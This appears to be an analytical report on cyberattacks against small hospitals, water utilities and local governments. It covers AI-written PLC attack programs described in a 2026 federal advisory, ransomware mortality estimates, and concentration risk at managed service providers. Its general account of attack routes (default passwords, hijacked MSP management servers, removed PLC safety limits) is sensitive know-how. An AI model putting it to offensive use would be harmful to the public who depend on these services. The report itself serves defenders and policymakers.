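The main evidence about AI is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, which the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published on 19 August 2026. It describes attackers who use AI to write programs for breaking into Siemens PLCs in the United States and disguise those programs as ordinary monitoring software. The targets include factories, energy companies, water utilities, chemical plants and food producers. The agencies call this "an active threat" rather than a theoretical one.

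The activity the agencies describe is mostly preparation. They think the attackers are testing their methods on particular PLC models and studying the sites that use them, so that they can cause disruption later. The programs can read and change a PLC's settings, and the agencies have seen attackers do both. The advisory lists disruption, accidents and damaged equipment as possible consequences, but does not report that any of them has happened.

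The federal warnings differ on nearly every point that would connect AI to the July disruptions.

| Warning | Attacker named | Equipment | Effects reported | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April, updated 22 July | Iranian-affiliated group | Rockwell, Schneider Electric, Siemens | Disruption, financial loss, disabled alarms | None described |
| 30 July | None | Rockwell | Lost control, low pressure, flooding | None described |
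| 19 August | None | Siemens | Reconnaissance and preparation | AI-written attack programs |

The same group could have locked operators out of Rockwell devices in July while using AI to prepare attacks on Siemens devices. The 22 July update says the Iranian-affiliated group had targeted Siemens equipment, and the August advisory says attacks on PLCs extend beyond Siemens. None of the agencies has publicly made this connection, though, and the FBI had seen only Rockwell equipment affected when it issued the 30 July warning. Sabin's article mentions the AI-written programs alongside "a device" that had played a key role in the water attacks. PLCs in general did play that role, but readers could conclude that attackers had used the AI-written programs in Minnesota.

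Nothing published since August seems to settle whether the attackers used AI. The November report adds no new information about how they worked. Stronger evidence would be an AI-written program recovered from one of the July victims, or an AI company's records of a user preparing the attack. Investigators had the attacker's files in the Monterrey case, but no comparable material from the water attacks is public.

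Missing evidence offers limited reassurance, because small utilities may have had little for investigators to examine. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the affected PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem with no firewall in between. The FBI and EPA advised utilities to turn on the modems' activity logs and review them regularly, which suggests that some had not been doing so.

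### Why the attackers did not need AI

According to McLaughlin, the attackers appeared to target devices that were open to the internet with no extra protection, such as those still using the default username and password. These logins often leak online or are easy to guess. Someone who has them can log in as the owner would, without finding a vulnerability or writing an exploit, which are the technical tasks at which AI has improved most.

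Attacking dozens of places at once does not require AI either. If many utilities use the same device with the same weakness, an ordinary program can make the same change to each one. The 2023 attackers compromised at least 75 devices when AI models were far less capable, and they wrote replacement control programs for some of the equipment. A state-backed group that had studied American infrastructure for years already had most of the knowledge it needed.

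AI could still have saved the attackers time. Mueller told Sabin that attackers once might have had to obtain a device or study technical manuals to target it successfully. A model can now explain the manual and draft the program. The August advisory says that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to attack industrial equipment, though it gives no measurements. Better tools could enable attackers who lack a state's experience. They could also help an experienced group move on to unfamiliar equipment, as the attackers in the August advisory seem to be doing.

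In July, though, the decisive weakness was that strangers could connect to the controls. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin about choosing not to install internet-connected technology at a wastewater system because keeping it secure would take too much money, time and expertise. A remote attacker cannot log in to a controller that has no outside connection, however good the attacker's AI is, but someone then has to travel to the site to adjust a pump or answer an alarm.

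AI is likely to matter more in attacks like the one described in the 22 July update. To remove a plant's safety limits while leaving everything else running, an attacker has to understand the program that controls it. The Iranian-affiliated group, unlike ZionSiphon's developer, had information about real plants because it copied control programs from its victims' equipment. An AI model could help someone who has never worked in a water plant understand a stolen program and identify the instructions that keep the process safe. No public report shows that the group used AI in this way.

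## What harm follows when a small operator is hit?

The July 2026 attacks stopped pumps and lowered water pressure, but no public account reports any illness. Ransomware attacks on hospitals have probably killed people. Local governments mostly lose money, working time and residents' personal data. The harm depends largely on how long people can wait for the service. Residents can drink from the town's water tank for some hours and wait an extra month for a building permit, but a stroke patient needs a brain scan immediately.

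### Deaths in hospitals under attack

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the main estimate of how many patients die. It links a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mostly covers people aged 65 and over. An earlier working paper of the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) describes 74 attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients fell by 17 to 25%, depending on the type of care, and took two to three weeks to recover. Hospitals received 26% fewer emergency patients by ambulance.

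Because a hospital under attack treats fewer and perhaps different patients, a change in its overall death rate would be hard to interpret. The researchers therefore concentrated on people who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack. Such people tend to be sicker than patients who have already gone home, so the study also needed to know how large that difference normally is. For each group of hospitals, the researchers calculated

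gap = death rate of patients present at the start of the attack − death rate of patients whose stays ended in the previous five weeks.

The estimated effect of an attack is the gap at the attacked hospitals minus the gap at comparison hospitals over the same dates, adjusted for age, illness and type of treatment. One comparison group included similar hospitals in the same state that were far enough away to be unlikely to receive the victim's patients. The other included hospitals attacked at least five weeks later, in case victims differ from hospitals that are never attacked.

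About 3.7% of the patients in the data died in hospital. Neprash and colleagues estimate that an attack raised this rate by 1.27 percentage points compared with the first comparison group (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 2.1) and by 1.40 points compared with the second (about 0.5 to 2.3). These estimates amount to a 34 to 38% increase in deaths, or one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients who were in hospital when the attack began.

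*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies from 13 countries, cites an estimate of 69 to 76 extra deaths among Medicare patients over six years, or about one per attack. If the same effect applied to small hospitals with 25 Medicare inpatients each, about one extra death would be expected for every three attacks. Most attacks on small hospitals would then cause no such death, and even a hospital where one occurred might not recognise it.

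The studies in the review suggest how patients come to harm. Doctors who could not open a chemotherapy system had to reconstruct doses from memory. If staff did not learn of a drug allergy at admission, they were unlikely to discover it later on the ward. Laboratories took longer to return blood test results and made more mistakes with names and case numbers.

The estimate of deaths is uncertain. Without the two largest attacks, the increase against the first comparison group was only slightly smaller, at 1.15 points, but its confidence interval just included zero. The working paper found an increase of only 0.77 points against a broader group of hospitals in the same state, so the result depends partly on the choice of comparison. McGlave and colleagues also found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Attacks may have brought forward some deaths that would have happened soon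 anyway, or the 30-day measure may include too many unrelated deaths to show an effect of this size.

Other studies give mixed results. Straw and colleagues discuss one that found no difference in mortality between years with and without a ransomware attack, but a rise lasting a few weeks is easy to miss in annual figures. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) report in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* that research on WannaCry, the 2017 attack that disrupted the National Health Service, found no change in deaths during the week of the attack. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study of English hospitals, found that those affected by WannaCry had a higher mortality index in 2017, but an attack that lasted about a day is unlikely to have raised the index for a whole year. The affected hospitals may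 have had other problems, of which outdated computers were one sign.

No independent team appears to have repeated the Medicare analysis. Rutgers iPHD's *Understanding the impact of hospital ransomware attacks on health outcomes* describes an ongoing study of New Jersey hospitals. Official reports of harm are a poor substitute, because staff usually file them through the computer system that the attack has disabled. Straw and colleagues collected Reddit posts by hospital workers, some of whom said their employers had discouraged them from reporting problems. The posts describe kinds of harm that journals miss, but they can't show how common those harms are.

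The Medicare study's results may not apply to the smallest hospitals. Only 7% of the attacked hospitals in the study were critical access hospitals, compared with 20% of the matched hospitals that were not attacked. Small hospitals treat fewer very sick patients, which could make an attack less deadly, but they also have fewer staff to carry messages and check doses by hand.

### Neighbouring hospitals and long journeys

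Patients whom a hospital turns away have to go elsewhere. In May 2021 ransomware disabled four hospitals in San Diego County for about a month. Together, the four normally handled a quarter of the region's inpatients. Dameff and colleagues measured what happened at two nearby emergency departments run by a different organisation. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) followed cardiac arrest patients at the same two hospitals.

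| At two hospitals that were not attacked | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Median wait for a treatment area | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
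| Median time from arrival to brain scan | 19 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital with good brain function | 4 of 10 | 1 of 22 | 5 of 12 |

The two departments treated twice as many stroke patients without taking longer to scan them, but many people with less urgent problems gave up and left. Visits stayed above their earlier level after the attack ended, so part of the increase may have had another cause.

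The cardiac arrest figures are alarming but come from very few people. Survival with good brain function fell from 40% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 74%) to 4.5% (almost zero to 23%). Pham and colleagues suggest that longer ambulance journeys or overcrowding may have been responsible, but they lacked the journey times needed to tell.

Across many attacks, Neprash and colleagues found no detectable increase in deaths among patients who were already in neighbouring hospitals. This is consistent with the San Diego results, because patients who have already been admitted no longer depend on the ambulance and the emergency department the way a person whose heart stops at home does.

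The harm to patients seems to depend partly on how much spare capacity nearby hospitals have. *Emergency Department Closures and Patient Outcomes*, a review of research on permanent closures, reports that one-year mortality rose by 2.39% at nearby hospitals that were already nearly full but did not change significantly at emptier ones. *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding* summarises a Californian study of almost a million admissions, which found that the odds of dying in hospital were 5% higher when emergency departments were especially crowded.

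For rural patients, the next hospital may have room but be too far away. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) compares attacked rural and urban hospitals in the Medicare data. In the first week, admissions fell by similar amounts at rural and urban hospitals (15% and 17%), but emergency visits fell by only 10% at rural hospitals, compared with 19% at urban ones. Rural patients may keep coming because they have no alternative. The median journey to the nearest unaffected hospital was over 30 minutes for rural patients and under 10 minutes for urban ones, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. The journey would be much longer for patients of Sky Lakes, which is 72 miles from the next hospital.

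Diverting ambulances is riskier in rural areas because the journeys are longer. Neprash, McGlave and colleagues found in *Understanding the Rise of Ransomware Attacks on Rural Hospitals* that a third of the attacks on rural hospitals led to diversion and 42% to delayed or cancelled care. Nobody seems to have measured how many patients died on the longer journeys.

An attack can also do lasting damage to a hospital's finances. McGlave and colleagues estimate that an average hospital loses about $1.5 million in revenue, or 0.66% of its yearly total, before paying for repairs. Most hospitals have profit margins in the low single digits. Eaton (2024) reported that a rural hospital in Illinois blamed its 2023 closure on an attack that had left it unable to bill insurers for months. The hospital's account doesn't prove that it would have survived without the attack. *New study to examine the effects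 of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) describes a study, funded only this year, that the University of Minnesota calls the first to examine such long-term effects on rural hospitals and those that serve poor patients.

### From a stopped pump to unsafe water

Water utilities have a larger margin for error because several safeguards can keep a computer failure from harming people's health. The first is stored water, which kept Braham supplied in July. It runs out fastest on a hot day or during a large fire. Some very small systems have no elevated tank, only a pressure vessel that holds enough water for a short time.

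Physical limits work even if an intruder controls the computer. A chemical pump can deliver only so much per hour, and it cannot add more than its supply tank contains. A mechanical float can stop a pump when a tank is full, regardless of the PLC's commands. These devices suit a utility without security staff because nobody has to watch them and an attacker cannot change them remotely. But small plants do not always have them. An engineer may have set the limits in software to save money, and the attackers removed software limits in the case described in the 22 July federal update.

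Alarms give operators time to act, but an alarm that depends on the same PLC as the equipment it monitors can fail when the PLC does. A separately wired alarm is more reliable, but someone still has to answer it, and a plant's only employee may be asleep or working at another site.

An operator with a hand-held kit can measure chlorine in the water in a few minutes without using the plant's computers, but a laboratory usually needs about a day to test for bacteria. Because of this delay, utilities that lose pressure tell residents to boil their water before knowing whether it is contaminated. A boil-water order doesn't show that the water has made anyone ill. Federal rules require fewer routine samples from smaller systems, so these systems depend more on an operator noticing a problem and testing for it.

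The last safeguard is staff who can run the plant by hand. Not every operator can do this, and a small utility may depend on an integrator to tell it which settings are correct.

How long a small water system could run manually depends mostly on the number of staff. A plant that needs someone present at all times requires 168 hours of work a week, which is more than four people working 40 hours each. If the plant can fill its tank in eight hours a day, it needs 56 hours a week, still too many for one person to sustain. By this calculation, a utility with a single operator could manage for several days but would need help within a week or two. Pumps and wells at scattered sites would add driving time. No public study appears to have measured how long small utilities can operate this way.

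These safeguards have mostly held so far. The observed harm to the public from the 2026 attacks has been outages, some flooding, low pressure and orders to boil water. Contamination could plausibly make people ill if several safeguards failed together and nobody noticed, and a fire could plausibly spread because the hydrants had no pressure. Neither appears in the public record of these attacks. The record may be incomplete, but an outbreak of illness across a town would be harder to overlook than one extra death in a hospital.

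### St. Paul without its network

Cyberattacks on local governments rarely threaten lives directly, but recovery can take longer than at a hospital or a water plant. On 25 July 2025, St. Paul's security systems detected suspicious activity involving a backup server. Staff disabled the accounts involved, hired an incident-response firm the next day and shut down the wider network on 28 July, according to the City of Saint Paul's *Cyber Incident Report* (2026). Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout* (2025) adds that the city shut everything down once it saw the attackers encrypting data. A town that didn't monitor its network would probably not have discovered the attack until it received the ransom note.

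Emergency calls to 911 continued to work after the cyberattack on St. Paul, but the city lost payment portals and had to restore library systems and payroll. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *St. Paul public internet returns, marking milestone in cyberattack response* (2025) reported that some services stayed offline for more than a month and that public internet access at city buildings returned only on 18 September, eight weeks after the attack. About 3,500 employees had to reset their passwords, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul cyberattack*. The city was still recovering in November.

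The city refused to pay a ransom, and the attackers published about 43 gigabytes of data from its parks department. A review of the files found that the attackers had taken personal information about 12,484 people, including some Social Security numbers. The city announced the leak in August 2025 but was still notifying those people individually in July 2026.

St. Paul's immediate response cost $2.5 million, including more than $2 million for services such as consultants, according to figures from the television station KSTP cited in Hoodline's *Cyber Shakedown Sticks St. Paul With $2.5 Million Cleanup Tab* (2026). The state provided $1.2 million in disaster aid. The mayor's 2026 budget proposed another $1 million to finish restoring systems and strengthen their defences, MeriTalk SLG reported.

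St. Paul has roughly 300,000 residents, so the immediate response cost about $8 per resident. A small town has fewer computers to repair, but it still needs investigators, lawyers and new equipment. If a town of 3,000 spent one-twentieth as much as St. Paul, it would pay $125,000, or about $42 per resident. The total would be slightly more than the yearly salary of a security specialist, which the town could not afford before the attack.

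For residents, the harm depends on which service fails. A late building permit is a nuisance, but a late welfare payment could leave somebody without food, and a dispatcher without a working computer may send an ambulance more slowly. St. Paul avoided the worst of these harms. Straw and colleagues found posts by American emergency workers who described losing a 911 line during an attack on a health-care organisation. The workers posted anonymously and didn't say whether anyone was harmed as a result.

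### When many operators need help at once

If AI makes attacks more frequent but they remain scattered, total harm should rise roughly in proportion to their number, so twice as many attacks on hospitals would cause about twice as many deaths. Attacks that happen at the same time can do more damage than the same number spread over a year, because the victims compete for help.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state's responders can help two towns at a time and each town takes a week to restore. Ten attacks spread over a year cause 10 weeks of disruption in total. If the same 10 attacks all happen on one day, the last two towns wait four weeks for help and the total rises to 30 weeks, even though no individual attack is more severe.

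St. Paul had help from the Minnesota National Guard's cyber team, federal agencies and a private firm. A year later, attackers hit more than 30 Minnesota water systems within days. Many of those failures were simple enough for local staff to handle, as in Braham, and public accounts do not describe utilities waiting for specialists. Thirty ransomware attacks as complicated as St. Paul's would have strained responders much more, because that one attack kept investigators busy for months.

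Mutual aid, in which neighbouring utilities lend each other staff and equipment, has a similar weakness. It works well after a storm because utilities outside the storm's path have people to spare. But a cyberattack may disable utilities that use the same equipment or contractor at the same time, wherever they are, and a manager who fears being next is unlikely to send their only operator to another town.

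Hospitals can run out of neighbours too. If a fraction f of a region's hospital capacity is under attack and those hospitals turn away a fraction s of their patients, the extra load on the others is

s × f / (1 − f).

In the Medicare data, hospitals under attack treated about a fifth fewer patients. At that rate, an attack on a quarter of the region's capacity leaves the remaining hospitals with about 7% more patients. The increase is 20% if half the capacity is attacked and 60% if three-quarters is. This calculation assumes that patients spread out evenly, but the nearest hospitals receive more than their share. Emergency visits at the two San Diego hospitals rose by 15% when a quarter of the region's capacity was affected. The load would also be higher if the attacked hospitals had to turn away more than a fifth of their patients.

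About 4% of American hospitals suffered a ransomware attack between 2016 and 2021, but McGlave and colleagues estimate that the attacks affected one hospital market in four. Most of those markets had enough working hospitals to absorb the patients. Attacks on several hospitals in one market would use up that spare capacity, and in a rural area two attacks might be enough.

The nearest measured example of simultaneous failure on a national scale is the accident of 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) detected network disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals for which they had data, or about a third. They measured failures of internet-based services, about a fifth of which directly supported patient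 care, and did not count deaths or injuries. No one knows how many patients would die if attackers caused such a failure and kept it going for weeks.

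## Do shared technology providers reduce the risk or spread it?

CrowdStrike's faulty update reached so many hospitals on one day because they, or companies they relied on, used the same product. Small operators also share suppliers, since few can afford specialists of their own. A shared supplier lets one competent team protect hundreds of organisations, but an attacker who breaks into that team's systems could reach all of them.

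### What access each supplier holds

Managed service providers (MSPs) have the widest access. An MSP installs updates, manages accounts and backups, and repairs faults for its clients, mostly from its own offices. Its staff use remote-management software, which can install programs and change settings on many client computers at once, as Beaudet (2026) explains in *Cybersecurity Threat Advisory*. An intruder who takes over the MSP's management server can do the same.

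Small organisations accept this risk partly because they would otherwise have nobody to do the work. *A Qualitative Synthesis of Cyberattack Trends in Managed Service Providers* (2026), a review of ten attacks, lists technical expertise and predictable costs among the reasons for using these providers. The saving is largest for round-the-clock work such as network monitoring, which takes about five full-time people. If each costs $120,000 a year, a town would pay $600,000 a year for its own team, while 100 towns sharing one would pay $6,000 each.

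An integrator usually has access to fewer computers, but they include the ones that run pumps and valves. It may also be the only company with the passwords and a current copy of the control program. The federal advisory of August 2026 warned about contractors' remote access. An integrator can also spread a weakness without being attacked itself. If it leaves the same factory password on controllers at 30 plants, an attacker who gets into one can get into the other 29. Contractors' use of similar set-ups across sites may have helped the July 2026 attackers in this way.

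Suppliers of billing, emergency dispatch or laboratory services hold a client's data and do the work on their own systems, often with no control over the client's computers. When an attack disables such a supplier, its clients lose a service and perhaps their data, but the attacker does not automatically get into their networks.

### One provider protecting many clients

In the 2026 MSP compromise with the best counts of affected businesses, an attack spread through one provider and another contained it. On 15 April, attackers used a highly privileged account at an MSP to install remote-access programs on its clients' networks. Huntress, a managed detection and response (MDR) firm, isolated 78 businesses, which cuts off an intruder but also interrupts work. It saw the attackers exploit their access at four of the MSP's customers, according to Huntress' *Threat Advisory* (2026).

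Seventy-eight businesses without security staff could hardly have done this themselves. But Huntress does not estimate how many of them the attackers would otherwise have reached, or say whether any was a utility, hospital or local government. The attackers probably got in through a flaw that could have been patched since February. If so, the provider, which clients paid to install their updates, had left its own software unpatched for two months.

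In a 2025 case, attackers took over an MSP's management software and used it to send ransomware to its clients. Sophos' *DragonForce actors target SimpleHelp vulnerabilities to attack MSP, customers* reports that Sophos' own product blocked the encryption on one customer's network. Sophos and Huntress both sell the protection whose success they describe. No independent study seems to compare small operators that have a provider with similar ones that don't, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The research company Forrester reports that MDR firms began programmes for municipalities after the water attacks, so more small operators may soon have a provider.

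### A hundred towns with one provider

The numbers in this example are invented. A hundred towns look after their own computers, and each has a 5% chance of suffering a serious attack in any year, whatever happens to the others. On average, attackers hit five towns a year. The towns then all hire the same MSP. Its updates and monitoring cut each town's own risk to 2%, but there is now also a 2% chance each year that an attacker gets into the MSP and hits all 100 towns together. The average number of victims becomes

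0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × (0.02 × 100) = 3.96.

Each town's yearly risk has fallen from 5% to about 4%. But the chance that attackers hit all 100 towns in the same year has risen from practically zero, when the towns were independent, to one in 50. If the MSP's own risk were above about 3.1%, each town's yearly risk would also be higher than before.

Counting victims understates the change because it leaves out the time towns spend waiting for help. If responders can again restore two towns a week, five scattered attacks cause about five weeks of disruption in total. If attackers hit all 100 towns together, the last two wait 49 weeks for help, and the total is 2,550 weeks. The yearly average rises to about 53 weeks, even though 49 years in 50 have less disruption than before.

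| Invented figures | No provider | One provider | One provider, four separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each town's yearly risk | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Average number of victims a year | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of a year without any victim | 0.6% | 13% | 12% |
| Chance that attackers hit all 100 towns | Practically zero | 2% | Practically zero |
| Average disruption a year, in weeks | 5 | 53 | 15 |

The last column shows the clients divided into four groups of 25, with separate accounts and systems, so an intruder who gets into one group cannot reach the others. Each group has its own 2% chance of a shared attack. The average number of victims stays the same, but disruption falls by more than two-thirds because the queue for help is much shorter.

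Joining a shared provider lowers a town's own risk by the same amount whether or not the provider separates its clients, so each town has good reason to join either way and is unlikely to pay extra for separation. The state has much more to gain from separation because it has to rescue all the towns.

### Attacks that spread through MSPs

Kaseya, an American company, makes remote-management software for managed service providers (MSPs). In July 2021 the criminal group REvil exploited flaws in it to send ransomware through MSPs to their clients. Kaseya estimated that the attack reached fewer than 60 of its direct customers but up to 1,500 of the businesses they served. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop had to close hundreds of shops because a contractor that looked after its tills used the software. *A Qualitative Synthesis of Cyberattack Trends in Managed Service Providers* notes that Kaseya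 had received a report of the flaws before the attack.

Two years earlier, in August 2019, attackers had compromised one MSP and used it to spread ransomware to 23 local public bodies in Texas. According to iTnews' *Texas local authorities recovering from mass ransomware hit*, more than half had recovered two weeks later, whereas the responders in the invented example would have restored only four. A large state can bring in extra people, and one repair method may work for many victims of the same attack, so the example's 2,550 weeks is probably too pessimistic for a state like Texas. It may be more realistic for a small state, or for an attack that hits several states at once.

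A managed service provider (MSP) may not survive an attack. ProPublica's *The New Target That Enables Ransomware Hackers to Paralyze Dozens of Towns* describes a provider to dental clinics that was hit by ransomware in July 2019. It told its clients it was not optimistic about a full or timely recovery and advised them to find outside help. It closed soon afterwards, leaving the clinics without their data or the people who understood their networks.

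One employee's mistake at a managed service provider (MSP) can expose its customers to attack. In January 2025, an MSP administrator received a convincing email that imitated a security alert and gave up a password. The attackers then used ransomware against the MSP's customers, according to Sophos' *Qilin affiliates spear-phish MSP ScreenConnect admin, targeting customers downstream*.

Competing MSPs may all use the same management software, which makes its maker another common point of failure. On 31 July 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw in software from N-able, another large supplier, two days before the company released a working fix. Sophos's *N-able N-central exploitation results in RMM tool deployment* reports one compromised organisation among Sophos customers and no evidence that the attacks spread widely.

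On 9 November a researcher, Sean Bales, published 33 alleged flaws in the same software, with demonstration code, without telling N-able first. The company took the version it hosts offline and told customers with their own servers to keep them off until they had updated them, according to *N-able Rushes Out N-central Fixes After 33 Zero-Days Go Public* (Mascellino, 2026). Its emergency update temporarily disabled remote control, so even MSPs that had not been attacked lost one of their usual ways of helping clients. A security firm saw attempts to exploit the flaws overnight, but only on decoy systems.

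Later that week, attackers exploited another new flaw within hours of its publication, according to Arghire's *Hackers Exploit New N-central Zero-Day Hours After PoC Publication* (2026). Beaudet reports that intruders used flaws in the software to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, a mild outcome given the access they had. An attack on N-able itself then disrupted two hosted email services and may have exposed login details, according to Arghire's *N-able Blames Service Disruption on Cyberattack* (2026). There seems to be no public count of the MSP clients attackers reached through any of these flaws.

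Such counts are typically missing. *A Qualitative Synthesis* began with 345 records of security events at IT providers between 2020 and 2025 and screened them down to 110 candidate incidents. It then dropped 62 of those because public information lacked technical details such as how the attackers got in. Nobody can therefore replace the invented 2% with a measured rate, and whether a typical MSP is above or below the 3.1% break-even point is a matter of judgement.

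### Other shared suppliers

The largest failures in health care involved suppliers that were not MSPs. Change Healthcare, owned by the insurance group UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Ransomware stopped much of this work in February 2024. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals the following month and found that 94% had suffered financially and 74% reported effects on patient care. The attackers also took data about roughly 193 million people, more than half the US population.

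UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the attackers used stolen login details on a remote-access service that did not require a second proof of identity. The company paid a ransom of $22 million. A rural hospital could have had excellent security and still lost its income for weeks, because the weakness was in another company's network. The hospital's only protection would have been cash reserves or a second way to submit claims, both hard to arrange on a thin profit margin.

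Synnovis runs laboratory tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. After a ransomware attack in June 2024, it could process only a fraction of its normal number of blood tests. The two worst-affected hospital trusts had to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England. King's College Hospital, which belongs to one of those trusts, said in 2025 that a long wait for a blood test result during the attack was one of several factors that contributed to a patient's death. This links a particular death to an attack, which the statistical estimates from Medicare data do not.

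In 2026 smaller suppliers had a run of failures that affected local governments and utilities:

- In July an attack on a telecoms company disrupted internet service in at least 23 towns in Maine. The connection was almost back to normal two days later, according to SC Media's *Cyberattack disrupts internet service for 23 Maine towns* (2026).
- In October an attack on a company that hosts websites and email affected county governments in Mississippi (Topping's *U.S.NEXT cyberattack disrupts websites and email in Mississippi* (2026)).
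- In November a possible attack on a supplier of dispatch software forced agencies in Vermont to use backup procedures, though 911 calls still worked (DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026)).

Another October failure involved CUSI, an Arkansas company that provides billing software and payment portals to utilities. *Suspected cyber incident at CUSI disrupts utility bill payments* (Topping, 2026) reports that six local water suppliers in Texas, Illinois, California and Colorado gave notice of payment problems. One blamed a security incident at its payment processor, but CUSI has not explained the cause. Customers paid by cash or cheque, and at least three suppliers had their portals working again within a week. In February, a confirmed ransomware attack on another payment company, BridgePay, had interrupted utility billing in Palm Bay,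 Florida, and Frisco, Texas.

The harm depends on whether clients have another way to do the work, so the number of clients is a poor guide to it. A billing failure across four states was a nuisance, but a town can still take a cheque over the counter. The loss of one laboratory company in one part of London delayed thousands of treatments, because a hospital cannot quickly find another laboratory to handle thousands of blood samples a day.

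### What AI changes

Providers were valuable targets before attackers had AI to help them. SecureWorld's *Why Managed Service Providers Are Now Ground Zero for Attacks* summarises a 2025 report by ConnectWise, which sells software to MSPs. The report says attackers increasingly bypass large, well-defended companies and break into MSPs to reach dozens or hundreds of small clients. In Herley's terms, the attacker spreads the effort of one intrusion over every client, so a town too poor to be worth attacking alone may be worth attacking as one of a hundred. AI strengthens this incentive if it reduces the work needed for each client, but it was already strong enough for the attackers in Texas in 2019.

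AI could make more difference after the attacker gets in. REvil did not need AI to lock many clients' computers in the same way, but finding each client's backups, choosing which data to steal and deciding how much to demand take separate work on every network. If that work takes 20 hours per client, three criminals working 40 hours a week would need about 17 weeks for 100 clients, and the MSP would have that long to notice them.

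AI agents could attack all 100 networks at once. If they matched GPT-6.2 Astra's results on AISI's hardest cyber range, they would gain control of half the networks within 15.4 hours, and the whole attack would cost roughly $17,000. A real attack might go faster, because an intruder with a managed service provider's privileges starts with much more access than the models had in the test.

Murphy and Stone predicted in 2025 that AI would matter most when many targets become open to attack at once, such as when someone finds a flaw in a widely used product. They cite a security company's demonstration in which AI agents stole data many times faster than attackers had in comparable incidents before AI. The demonstration shows that this speed is possible, but it isn't evidence that criminals have achieved it against a managed service provider's clients.

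No public account seems to describe an attacker using AI to work through an MSP's clients. The closest real cases are the 2025 extortion campaign and the July 2026 campaign against energy companies, neither of which is known to have started at an MSP. The accounts of the April compromise and of the exploited N-able flaws do not mention AI either. Attackers have exploited new flaws faster, but in November they could copy published demonstrations.

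Providers can also use AI to sort alarms so that each analyst can cover more networks. They might use the time saved to look more closely at each client, or to take on more clients with the same staff. *A Qualitative Synthesis* reports that managed service providers tend to put uptime before security because their contracts penalise outages, while security is hard to measure. That makes taking on more clients tempting, which would also leave more organisations dependent on each provider. Independent evidence of how providers use the time is lacking.

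### Contracts and separation

A town without a security specialist has trouble telling a careful provider from a careless one. Economists call this an agency problem, in which the client pays for work it cannot observe. A clean record helps less than it seems to, because most careless providers can truthfully claim one too, even over ten years. In the invented example, an MSP with a 2% yearly chance of a shared attack has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, and an MSP with twice that risk still has a 66% chance.

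A contract can specify some of the provider's work that the client cannot see. In *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers* (2022), the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand advised clients to make sure that the contract states who is responsible for each security task. Otherwise a town may assume that its MSP is watching the network at night when the town has paid only for repairs during office hours. The contract should also state how soon the MSP must install urgent patches and report an intrusion, and whether it may disconnect computers without first getting the town's approval.

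The dental clinics whose provider closed down also needed a copy of their passwords and network plans, and backups that the provider's accounts could not delete. An intruder who takes over the provider can delete whatever the provider can. This protection is cheap, but someone at the client has to keep the copies up to date and know where they are.

Compensation is less dependable. Contracts often cap a provider's liability at roughly a year's fees. Even without a cap, a small MSP might be able to compensate one client but could not pay everyone after a shared attack. If each of the 100 towns lost $125,000, their claims would total $12.5 million, and the company might go bankrupt before settling any of them.

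Keeping clients' systems separate is mainly the provider's job. The agencies told MSPs not to reuse administrator passwords across clients. An MSP can also require a second employee to approve any change that affects many clients, and try the change on a few of them first. These steps would limit the damage from an intruder or a faulty update like CrowdStrike's. They also cause delay, which is dangerous when attackers exploit a new flaw within hours, so urgent patches may need a faster process.

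The MSP that looks after a water utility's office computers doesn't need access to the pumps. The integrator does, but the utility can turn on that connection only for repairs. At a plant with one operator, this means someone has to call the operator, who may have to drive in, before the integrator can start. The delay is a real drawback during an outage, though probably a smaller one than the risk of leaving the connection open all year.

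### Judging a provider without expertise

A buyer cannot inspect everything, so the best questions are those whose answers an outsider can check. A town clerk can ask the MSP to restore a deleted file from last month's backup, and watch. She or he can also ask who would respond to an alarm at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, then arrange a test alarm at that hour. An MSP that used N-able's software in November should be able to give the date it installed each emergency update. Even someone who knows nothing about computers can learn something from an evasive answer.

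An independent audit adds some assurance if the buyer checks what it covered. A clean report on the provider's accounting system would not show whether its technicians share one password for all clients. Legal duties can also help, and the European Union's NIS2 directive already imposes some directly on managed service providers.

Several towns can also share the cost of an expert who assesses providers for all of them. This deals with the lack of knowledge but may increase concentration, because the expert's favourite provider could end up with every town in the county. Choosing two or three providers avoids that concentration only if they use different management software, which few buyers would think to check.

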